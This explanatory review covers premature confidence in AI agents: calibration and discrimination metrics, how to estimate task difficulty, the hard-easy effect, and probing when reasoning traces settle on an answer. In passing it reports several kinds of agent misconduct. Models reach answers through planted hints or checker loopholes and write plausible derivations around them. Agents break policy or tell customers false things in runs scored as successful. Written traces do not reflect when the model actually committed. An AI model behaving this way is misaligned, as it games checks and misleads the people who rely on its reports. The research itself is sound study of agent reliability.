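# Premature confidence on hard questions as a warning sign of unreliable AI agent output

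## What premature confidence is and how a warning signal is judged

A language model shows premature confidence when it commits to an answer before doing the work that should support it. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as search, a file editor or a command line. People who give work to an agent see the result but often little of how the agent reached it, so an easy-to-check sign that it settled too early would be very useful to them.

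*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a software engineer wants an agent to fix an error in a login service. The estimated chance of success is 72% before any code exists, 78% midway through the work, and 92% once the patch is complete. A further reviewer, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. All four estimates come from assessor agents that are separate from the coding agent but run on the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

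### The terms

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, including its reasoning, actions and tool outputs. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Stated confidence is the probability of success that a model gives when asked, like the 72% and the 92% above.

The commitment point is the moment in a trace or trajectory after which the answer or course of action no longer changes. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a paper on models that reason about pictures, measures it on multiple-choice questions by stopping the trace at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length and scoring every option at each stop. The commitment point is the first stop at which the model's final choice scores highest and remains highest through the end. In 33.8% of reasoning errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, the model had settled on the wrong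 option by the midpoint. The analysis covered only wrong answers, and the model may well settle on right answers just as early.

An early answer is not always premature. Someone who knows the capital of France should answer at once. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) reserve the term "premature commitment" for early settling that prevents useful revision. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it depends on what the agent would have found had it kept looking. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, avoids this problem by comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task at a state both visited. The commitment is premature if the failed run commits there and the successful run does something else. This method requires a successful run, which someone with only a single output rarely has.

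Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, use "confidence" in another sense. They stop a reasoning trace at eleven points, make the model answer immediately several times at each point, and count how often those answers match its final one. Confidence is premature when the match is already high at the start, and progressive when it rises as the reasoning continues. This method uses the model's answers rather than a stated probability, so a trace can show premature confidence even when its text is full of phrases like "perhaps" and "let me check".

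Abstention means declining to answer or act because the agent cannot do so reliably. When an agent abstains matters as much as whether it does. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight, then found no suitable replacement, and only then reported a problem. The paper also counts a request for clarification as abstention, but the two are better kept apart because an agent can continue the work once its question is answered.

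### The claim and its three signals

The claim under test is that an agent that commits early, asks few questions and shows little doubt on a hard task is more likely to make errors. Difficulty here means how likely the agent is to fail the task, estimated without using its confidence on the run in question. Otherwise, the agent's confidence would make the task look easy, and that apparent ease would then seem to justify the confidence.

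Time to commitment would be a useful warning if, among tasks of similar difficulty, runs that settle early fail more often than runs that settle late. Comparing across all tasks would be misleading because agents can settle quickly on easy tasks and get them right, and many such runs would make early commitment look harmless.

Clarification is harder to judge, because an agent's failure to ask questions is informative only when the task description is incomplete or ambiguous. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that on ordinary benchmarks an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement earns the same score as one that asked. So they removed or obscured necessary information and kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. This is a fair way to test whether agents ask, but it also makes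 silence lead to failure almost by design. The recipient of an agent's output therefore can't use the benchmark to judge how worrying silence is when the task may have had no gap. For silence to count as a warning sign, silent runs would have to fail more often than runs with relevant questions on the same incomplete tasks, and the difference would have to shrink or vanish on complete ones.

Doubt relative to difficulty is the gap between how confident the agent claims to be and how confident the task's difficulty warrants. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks of some kind but states 90% confidence on each. It is overconfident, but since its confidence is the same on every task, knowing this doesn't help anyone find the failures. If an agent states 90% on tasks of varying difficulty, the gap will be widest on the hardest tasks, which it also fails most often. The gap will then seem to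 predict errors well, even though all of the prediction comes from the difficulty estimate. Stated doubt is therefore useful only if adding it predicts errors better than difficulty alone.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with a very crude forecast based only on how many steps the agent had taken. Stated confidence did not consistently do better across four models and runs of up to 50 steps.

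### Calibration and discrimination

Studies of these signals report a few metrics, and readers can easily mistake a good score on one for a good score on another.

The base rate is the share of tasks in a set that the agent gets right. GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the models behind the opening example, had a base rate of 35% on 100 software tasks. At that rate, 100 outputs would include 35 right and 65 wrong.

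An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are right. If 35 of 100 outputs are right, an agent that gives every output 35% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for separating the right outputs from the 65 wrong ones. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any constant forecast equal to the base rate.

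Suppose a second agent reports 90% confidence in 60 outputs and 40% in the other 40. It gets 30 of the first group right and only 5 of the second. This agent is badly overconfident, but its confidence scores still help identify which outputs are more likely to be right. If a recipient accepts only the 90% outputs, 50% of the accepted outputs are right, compared with 35% if the recipient accepts them all.

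Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the overconfidence. It is calculated by grouping outputs into bins by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. The second agent has a gap of 40 points on 60% of its outputs and 27.5 points on the other 40%, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.35, while the constant agent's is 0, the best possible score.

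ECE depends on the choice of bins. An agent that states 70% confidence in half its outputs and 0% in the other half, and gets 35% right in each, has an ECE of 0.35 if each half has its own bin. If all the outputs share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 35%, so the ECE is 0.

The Brier score, which does not require bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the output is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The constant agent scores 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and the second agent scores 0.32. Every method that Kaddour and colleagues tried with GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.31 or worse, so anyone who knew the base rate could have beaten them all by forecasting 35% every time.

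Discrimination is how well a signal separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

The second agent's outputs make 35 × 65 = 2,275 such pairs. The right output scores higher in 1,050 of them, the wrong one scores higher in 150, and 1,075 are ties. The formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts each tie as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. The constant agent's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

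| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 35% for all 100 outputs | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 90% for 60 outputs, 40% for 40 | 0.35 | 0.320 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident, after rescaling | 50% for the same 60, 12.5% for the same 40 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.70 |

The last row shows the effect of using past results to replace each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that confidence. This recalibration removes the calibration error without changing the ranking of the outputs. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking because it combines a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, and a term fixed by the base rate. In the last row, the penalty is 0 and the credit is 0.034, which accounts for the improvement on 0.228.

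This happens with real agents too. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, recalibration greatly improved a probability score but changed AUROC by only −0.010. Training can have a similar effect. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered a small agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, closer to its step-level success rate of 0.057. Much of the apparent gain in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. The agent also got better at distinguishing success from failure, as AUROC early in the runs rose by 0.048 to 0.101, depending on the training reward.

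Newer models do not always improve in both calibration and discrimination. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

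For someone deciding which outputs to check, discrimination matters more than calibration, because past results can be used to correct poor calibration but not a poor ranking. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a strong average AUROC of 0.85 for stated confidence at the end of web-research runs. At the halfway point, none of their signals averaged above 0.60, which is not much better than chance. Even a decent AUROC leaves many errors when the base rate is low. For example, the agent with an AUROC of 0.70 still put 30 failures in its 90% group.

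### Wrong answers, flawed reasoning and unstable runs

An AUROC also depends on what the signal is supposed to predict, and studies of early commitment have used at least three different targets.

A warning signal can be judged by how well it finds wrong answers or by how well it finds flawed reasoning, which can still lead to a right answer. Gai and colleagues had a second model audit reasoning traces for gaps, contradictions and unsupported conclusions. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, the audit found at least one flaw in the reasoning for 67.2% of the correct answers and no flaws for 18.7% of the wrong ones. Some of the flagged flaws are probably the auditor's mistakes. Still, the mismatch is large enough that a signal could be good at finding flawed reasoning and poor at finding wrong answers.

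Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, extended this target to shortcut reasoning, where a model reaches its answer through a planted hint or a loophole in the checker and then writes a plausible derivation around it. Their highest AUROC, 0.947, came from maths problems with hidden hints, using a method that requires the correct answer. By the study's definitions, both groups in that comparison had correct answers, so the result is good evidence that early confidence marks shortcuts but no evidence that it marks errors.

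Whether a flawed process matters when the result is right depends on the task. It may not matter when an agent looks up a date, but it does when the agent issues a refund against company policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a GPT-5 judge to audit three models' successful runs on τ-bench. In 27% to 78% of those runs, the judge found violations such as breaking a rule or telling the customer something false.

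The remaining target is unstable behaviour, meaning that the agent does different things when it repeats a task. Stability is easy to mistake for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. An agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both score 1. An agent that succeeds half the time gets the lowest score, 0.

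Consistent failure is common enough to matter. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. It got 64 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time. They used the model's internal states in three partial runs to predict which questions would produce variable runs, with an average AUROC of 0.81. When they used internal states to predict whether a given run would be correct, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.56.

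## Establishing how hard the task is

The recipient has to estimate how hard the task is before interpreting the agent's speed, silence or certainty. Without that estimate, committing early to an answer can look like a good sign.

In an invented example, an agent does 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. A reviewer notes whether the agent committed to an answer early or late on each task, and later learns which outputs were wrong.

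| Tasks | Early commitments | Errors | Late commitments | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Hard | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 18 (18%) | 100 | 33 (33%) |

Timing makes no difference on the easy tasks, but on the hard ones early commitments are wrong far more often. The totals in the bottom row would still lead the reviewer to trust early commitments more, because 80 of the 100 were on easy tasks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If easy and hard tasks get equal weight, the error rate is 37.5% for early commitment and 22.5% for late.

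The invented pattern has some support in real data. Gai and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between progressive and premature traces on number puzzles widened at first as the puzzles got harder.

Tasks have to be sorted into easy and hard fairly accurately for the warning sign to work. If a random 10% of the tasks in the example were mislabelled, the error rates among tasks labelled hard would be about 50% for early commitments and 39% for late ones. If 25% were mislabelled, the rates would be 33% and 37%, so early commitment would no longer indicate a higher error rate.

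The difficulty estimate also has to come from outside the run. If the reviewer judged difficulty by how easy the agent made each task look, and so filed the 20 early commitments on hard tasks under "easy", their 14 errors would move to the easy row and the reviewer would see no early commitments on hard tasks. Other evidence from the run has the same problem. An agent that gives up searching after two steps leaves a short, tidy trajectory, much like one from an easy task.

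Holding difficulty constant weakens some confidence signals more than others. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that the average AUROC for stated confidence fell from 0.765 across all attempts to 0.736 with difficulty held constant. A second method, which adjusts stated confidence using the results of similar past attempts, fell further, from 0.844 to 0.788. Difficulty explained only a modest part of either signal, but some of the second method's apparent advantage came from identifying hard questions.

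### Ways to measure difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty is the agent's failure rate over repeated runs of the same task, excluding the run being evaluated. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that even this measure depends on what counts as success. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, so the task is hard if the user takes the first output but fairly easy if they can test all five.

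A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of an agent's failure rate on a task. An agent with a true failure rate of 26% has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing ten runs without a failure. Public data rarely include even ten runs. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected results from 17 agent benchmarks for *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* and had an average of 1.2 attempts per agent on each task.

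For someone with a single task, grading repeated runs is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of one agent's run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, at $350 to $500. That is a problem for people who build benchmarks, but it works out to about a dollar per task, so someone with one task could afford ten more runs. However, a recipient who could tell which of the ten succeeded could probably check the original output too. Agreement between runs doesn't show that they succeeded, since an agent can be consistently wrong, as Mehta and Datta found. Repeated runs are most useful for recurring work, where someone has already checked the earlier results.

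Another option is the time a skilled person would need, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to track AI progress. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with an observed or estimated human time for each task. The people it times generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that these times are probably too long, because the people know much less about the task than a professional who does such work every day. A recipient who asks a colleague how long the same task would take them may get a much lower figure.

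Human time is an appealing measure of difficulty because the recipient can estimate it without running anything. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to estimate human hours from difficulty scores derived from models' results, so that benchmark builders don't have to time people either. According to Ge and colleagues, it found that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the time adds about the same amount of difficulty. But this relationship is an average, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, acknowledges that human time predicts agents' success imperfectly.

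Outside software development, a task's difficulty for people can be a much weaker guide to its difficulty for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, compared estimated times for a skilled user with agents' results. Agents found 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people hard, along with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones, mostly because of what they had to see and click. Checking an agent's work less carefully because a desktop task looks easy to a person will therefore often be a mistake.

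Expert labels have a similar weakness, because experts usually label what is hard for people. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared human-derived labels on two sets of competition maths problems with the failure rates of eight open models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC. Labels like these would put many tasks in the wrong row of the table above.

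A language model can do the labelling instead. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. This is cheap, but *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) warns that a separate model's rating may not match how hard the task is for the model doing it. Having the same model rate the task and do it doesn't solve this, because it may miss the same trap both times.

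### Learning from other models' failures

Bao and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get it wrong. When they study a model, they leave it out of the group so that its own errors can't raise the difficulty score they compare with its confidence. This meets the independence requirement better than any measure based on the agent itself.

A difficulty ranking depends on which models are in the group. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, the two groups' rankings had a median correlation of 0.818 on E2H-AMC but only 0.463 on HARP. The models' strength matters too. On the second-hardest quarter or so of one E2H-AMC sample, two small models averaged 23% and GPT-5.4 got 69%. On a similar band of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the small models averaged 10% and GPT-5.4 got 87%. The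 order carried over reasonably well, as GPT-5.4 also did worst on the problems that the small models always failed. So it makes sense to use other models' failures to rank tasks, and the agent's own record to estimate how often it will fail at each level.

Item response theory (IRT), a method for scoring exams such as the SAT, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. It sets the chance of success at σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. An agent with ability 3 has a 73% chance on the harder task. Because the model separates ability from difficulty, researchers can combine results from agents that attempted different tasks.

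Most recipients, however, have tasks that nobody has tried. Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty β of new coding tasks from their features, including a language model's ratings of how much specialist knowledge a task needs and how easy the result is to verify. On four benchmarks, their forecasts of success had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate.

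Part of that improvement depended on information a recipient won't have, such as the reference solution and the hidden tests. When the ratings were based on the problem statement alone, the AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.79, and the forecasts did no better than the baseline on GSO, a benchmark about making software faster. Performance also fell on benchmarks the predictor had never seen, to 0.696 at best on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO.

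Even those figures overstate how good the difficulty estimates are. Strong agents succeed more often, so a forecast can score well without any information about the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer showed this by assigning the same difficulty to every task in their collection, which still gave an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUROC to 0.806, although such a forecast can't rank tasks within a benchmark.

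They therefore measured how well predictions ranked tasks by difficulty within each benchmark. Their method has Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about a task without attempting it, measures how unpredictable that reasoning is to small open models, word by word, and combines this with other features of the task. The rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.399 on 5,230 tasks and 0.225 on unseen benchmarks. The length of the task description alone gave a correlation of about 0.1. The method's predictions can support a rough guess, but they are too inaccurate to sort individual tasks into the two rows of the opening example.

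Failure rates also reflect faults in the tasks themselves. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. The audit found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two audited tasks for which their method had predicted nearly average difficulty. One task's description lacked necessary information, and agents solved it only 9% of the time. The other showed signs of having been in models' training data, and agents solved it 72% of the time.

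These faults have different consequences for a recipient. Missing information makes the output more likely to be wrong, so the high failure rate reflects a real risk. A faulty test makes good outputs look wrong, so the failure rate overstates the danger. Familiarity makes the failure rate understate the danger, because an agent that has seen a public solution may find a similar private task much harder.

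### The hard-easy effect

Once difficulty is known, it can be compared with confidence, as psychologists have long done with people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and found that people were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.

People and agents can be overconfident on hard questions even if difficulty doesn't impair their judgement. A judge who states 70% confidence on every question can show this pattern, and so can one who adjusts confidence in the right direction but only half as far as accuracy moves.

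| Share right | Constant judge | Gap | Half-responsive judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | −20 points | 80% | −10 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | +20 points | 60% | +10 points |
| 30% | 70% | +40 points | 50% | +20 points |

Both judges are underconfident on the easiest set and most overconfident on the hardest. The constant judge's confidence doesn't depend on the question, so its overconfidence on hard questions can't come from a failure specific to them.

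Noise has a similar effect. In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994), Erev, Wallsten and Budescu attributed the conflict between studies that found people overconfident and studies that found them underconfident to random error in judgements. When two quantities are imperfectly related, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other. Question sets with very low accuracy therefore tend to have confidence that isn't as low, which looks like overconfidence, and the reverse happens on very easy sets.

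Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, added two more sources of distortion. First, the scale has limits. If people must answer between 50% and 100%, they can't be overconfident on a set they get entirely right, and any error at the top of the scale can only be downward. Second, the same measurement of accuracy is used both to define difficulty and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. If confidence and true accuracy are both 75% on four sets of questions, but chance makes the observed accuracy 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the "hard" sets will show 5 points of overconfidence and the "easy" sets 5 points of underconfidence.

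The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Quiz writers like questions where the obvious clue misleads. For example, many people would guess from New York's colder winters that it is farther north than Rome, but Rome is slightly farther north. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of selected questions with 35 samples drawn at random from a defined set, such as all large German cities. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1.

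AI benchmarks can have the same bias. HiL-Bench, for example, uses tasks picked because models fail them, so an agent's overconfidence on those tasks is weak evidence of how overconfident it would be in a normal week's work.

Juslin and colleagues then corrected 17 of their own samples for the scale and for the double use of accuracy. To correct for the double use, they split each sample in half, using one half to measure accuracy and the other to measure overconfidence. Before the corrections, each 10-point drop in accuracy went with 6.3 more points of overconfidence. After them, the figure was 2.0, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They advised caution because errors in the two corrections can add up.

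The objection doesn't explain all overconfidence. Even on randomly drawn questions, Juslin and colleagues found 5 points of overconfidence in the harder samples. Harvey (1997) also argued that some remains after researchers correct the selection of questions, and that "overconfidence" in the regression account means something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the hard-easy effect must appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations.

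If nearly every judge is more overconfident on hard tasks, finding this pattern in an agent reveals little about how the agent thinks. But a recipient should still trust an agent's stated 90% confidence less on a hard task than on an easy one, whether the cause is bias, noise or a habit of always saying 90%.

### Whether language models notice difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids several of these problems. The researchers gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and minimum age, and asked each model to guess the person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true chance from official US life tables, so they could set the difficulty themselves, without noise from a small sample of answers or a biased choice of questions.

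The models showed a strong hard-easy effect, meaning they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%. The limits of the scale may have contributed, since when the true chance is 10%, an estimate has far more room to be too high than too low.

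The models behind these averages differed widely. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where the constant judge above would score 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to the margin. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053, and the five reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before answering, averaged 0.168, against 0.732 for the other six. The reasoning models clearly could adjust their confidence to difficulty here, but the question stated the margin, and an agent's task rarely states how hard it is.

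Model size may matter too. According to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), an earlier comparison, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), found that larger models showed the human pattern, while smaller ones were overconfident on both easy and hard tasks.

Agents working at a command line show a weaker version of the effect. In *Blind Spots* (2026), all the models lowered their forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell. Overconfidence rose by only 2 to 3 points, from 13 to 15 for GLM-5.2 and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so most of it was already present on the easier benchmark.

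Models can lower their forecasts on a harder benchmark more easily than they can pick out the hard tasks within it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that most models could predict their own success better than chance, though all were overconfident. Models' ratings of difficulty seem to be less precise. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that they recognised the very hardest problems as hard, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding irrelevant information to a problem reduced accuracy most where the model had rated the problem easy. This is partly because accuracy can't fall much on problems a model already gets wrong, but it is still a reason not to skip checking a task because the agent called it easy.

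The consistency of a model's answers can indicate a question's difficulty better than the model's own rating. Bao and colleagues reworded each maths problem seven ways without changing its meaning, had the model answer each version, and counted how many of the 21 possible pairs of answers agreed. On one problem, Qwen3-8B answered the original correctly, but its answers to the rewordings were A three times, E twice and unusable twice. Only 4 of the 21 pairs agreed, and 75% of the reference models had failed the problem. Across the two maths sets, disagreement had an average correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with other models' failure rates, while the models' own difficulty ratings predicted difficulty only moderately well.

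A recipient can try this without knowing the right answer, but it takes several extra runs. The correlation was 0.486 among problems the model had answered correctly but only 0.179 among those it had got wrong, where the method is most needed.

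## Finding when a written chain of reasoning settles on its answer

A recipient who knows roughly how hard a task is can ask whether the model settled on its answer too early, but reading the trace isn't a reliable way to find out. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks and found that, on average, a model's internal commitment to an answer matched when the answer appeared in the text at only 61.9% of steps. Researchers therefore find the commitment point by interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer.

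### Checkpoint probing

In full, the probing procedure that Gai and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Let the model write its full trace, and note its final answer.
2. Cut the trace at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length. The 0% version contains only the question.
3. After each partial trace, add a prompt that makes the model give its final answer immediately, and sample several answers.
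4. Record the share of those answers that match the final answer from step 1.
5. Put the eleven shares in order to get a curve, and summarise its shape.

A match at one early checkpoint doesn't establish commitment, because the model's answer may change later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which used arithmetic problems, counted a model as committed only once its forced answer was correct and stayed correct at every later checkpoint. By that standard, the models usually committed near the end of the trace, even though they could sometimes answer correctly from the question alone.

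The late checkpoints are less informative than they look. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to copy the answer written in it and ignore the steps. Once a trace names a candidate answer, a forced answer may simply repeat it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the forcing prompt itself pushes the model towards an answer it might otherwise have kept questioning.

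### Turning the curve into one number

Gai and colleagues summarise each curve with Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and the shares. They call a trace premature if the correlation is below 0.4 and progressive otherwise. Because the correlation uses only ranks, it measures whether confidence rises. It doesn't measure how high confidence starts, as these invented curves show:

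| Curve | Share matching the final answer at 0%, 10%, ... 100% | Spearman | Weighted score | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 1.00 | −0.70 | 50% |
| High and flat | 90, 100, 100, 90, 100, 90, 100, 100, 90, 100, 100 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 96% |
| Low and noisy | 20, 0, 30, 10, 20, 0, 10, 30, 0, 20, 100 | 0.23 | −0.30 | 22% |
| High and creeping up | 90, 91, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100 | 1.00 | −0.07 | 95% |

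In the high, flat curve, the four 90s share rank 2.5 and the seven 100s share rank 8. Correlating those ranks with the checkpoint order gives 22/√(110 × 77) = 0.24. The same calculation for the low, noisy curve gives 25/√(110 × 105) = 0.23. Both curves count as premature, even though the model behind the noisy one had no settled answer until the very end. The creeping curve counts as progressive, even though its model was 90% committed before it started reasoning.

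Gai and colleagues also use a second summary, a weighted score. It multiplies the shares at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, then adds the results. A strongly negative score means a large rise, so the creeping curve no longer counts as gradual. However, any flat curve scores zero, whether it is high or low. Of the three numbers, only average height, which is close to the summary that Zhang and colleagues use, clearly separates an early decision from a long period of indecision.

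### Early commitment and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues tested two open models with 32 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The questions came from four benchmarks: CSQA (everyday common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (logic questions from the US law school admission test) and MuSR.

A monitor built on OpenAI's o3-mini then audited every trace. It split the text into single statements and checked each one against the question and the statements before it. It flagged misread questions, ignored evidence, unsupported claims, contradictions, and, most often, final answers that conflicted with the reasoning. In one trace, the model was asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It wrote that murder doesn't prevent a person from going to jail but probably causes it, and then answered "go to jail".

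| Benchmark | Flaws per premature trace | Flaws per progressive trace |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Gai and colleagues conclude that premature confidence strongly predicts flawed reasoning. That fairly describes the CSQA result and perhaps the LSAT one. On GPQA and MuSR, though, premature traces had only about a tenth more flaws, and on MuSR they had fewer flaws than the other traces at some cut-offs. The CSQA gap also shrinks to 0.24 against 0.19 when the cut-off is 0.8 instead of 0.4.

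At least one of the flagged flaws may be the monitor's mistake. The question asks which idea James might not like. The model writes that James would probably favour option D and then picks option A. That seems consistent, but Gai and colleagues present the trace as an example of a conflicting answer. When they replaced o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the monitor, the two agreed on whether a CSQA trace had any flaw 83.8% of the time. o3-mini found flaws in 40.0% of premature traces and 16.2% of progressive ones, while DeepSeek-R1 found a smaller difference, with 30.0% and 20.4%.

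Since wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning, Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison using correct answers only. On CSQA, 12.5% of premature traces had a flaw at a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 3.7% of progressive ones. At the default cut-off of 0.4, the figures were 10.0% and 4.8%. The two premature figures fit counts of 4 flawed traces in 32 and 2 in 20. On GPQA, the figures at the default cut-off were 71.4% and 56.8%. Premature traces were flawed more often in all three comparisons, as expected, but the evidence rests on few traces.

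The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in (467 + 524) − 55 = 936. The training rewarded the model for correct equations, and some versions stopped writing any reasoning. When the researchers told one of these to explain its thinking, it got 59 of 100 puzzles right and made 169 reasoning errors. A version that had kept writing its reasoning got 98 right and made 2 errors.

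In a separate test of 100 long traces, 37.3% of premature traces and 11.8% of progressive ones had a flaw. This comparison is skewed because, in Countdown, Gai and colleagues counted how often forced answers matched the correct answer, whereas elsewhere they used the model's own final answer. A trace that ends in a wrong answer will rarely match at any checkpoint, so its curve stays flat and low, and it counts as premature. It is fairer to compare only traces with correct answers, where the rates were 13.3% for premature traces and 6.2% for progressive ones. Only 17 traces were progressive, so the 6.2% must be one flawed trace out of 16.

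### Why hard problems might encourage it

Gai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on hard problems encourages models to commit to an answer early, even though guesses on such problems are rarely right. They explain this with two factors. Reasoning utility is how much accuracy a model gains by working towards its answer gradually, and reasoning accessibility is how often the model already produces gradual traces early in training. Utility pushes the model towards gradual reasoning, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. On a very hard problem, the model almost never produces a valid derivation, so the training has little to reward and the model ends up answering first.

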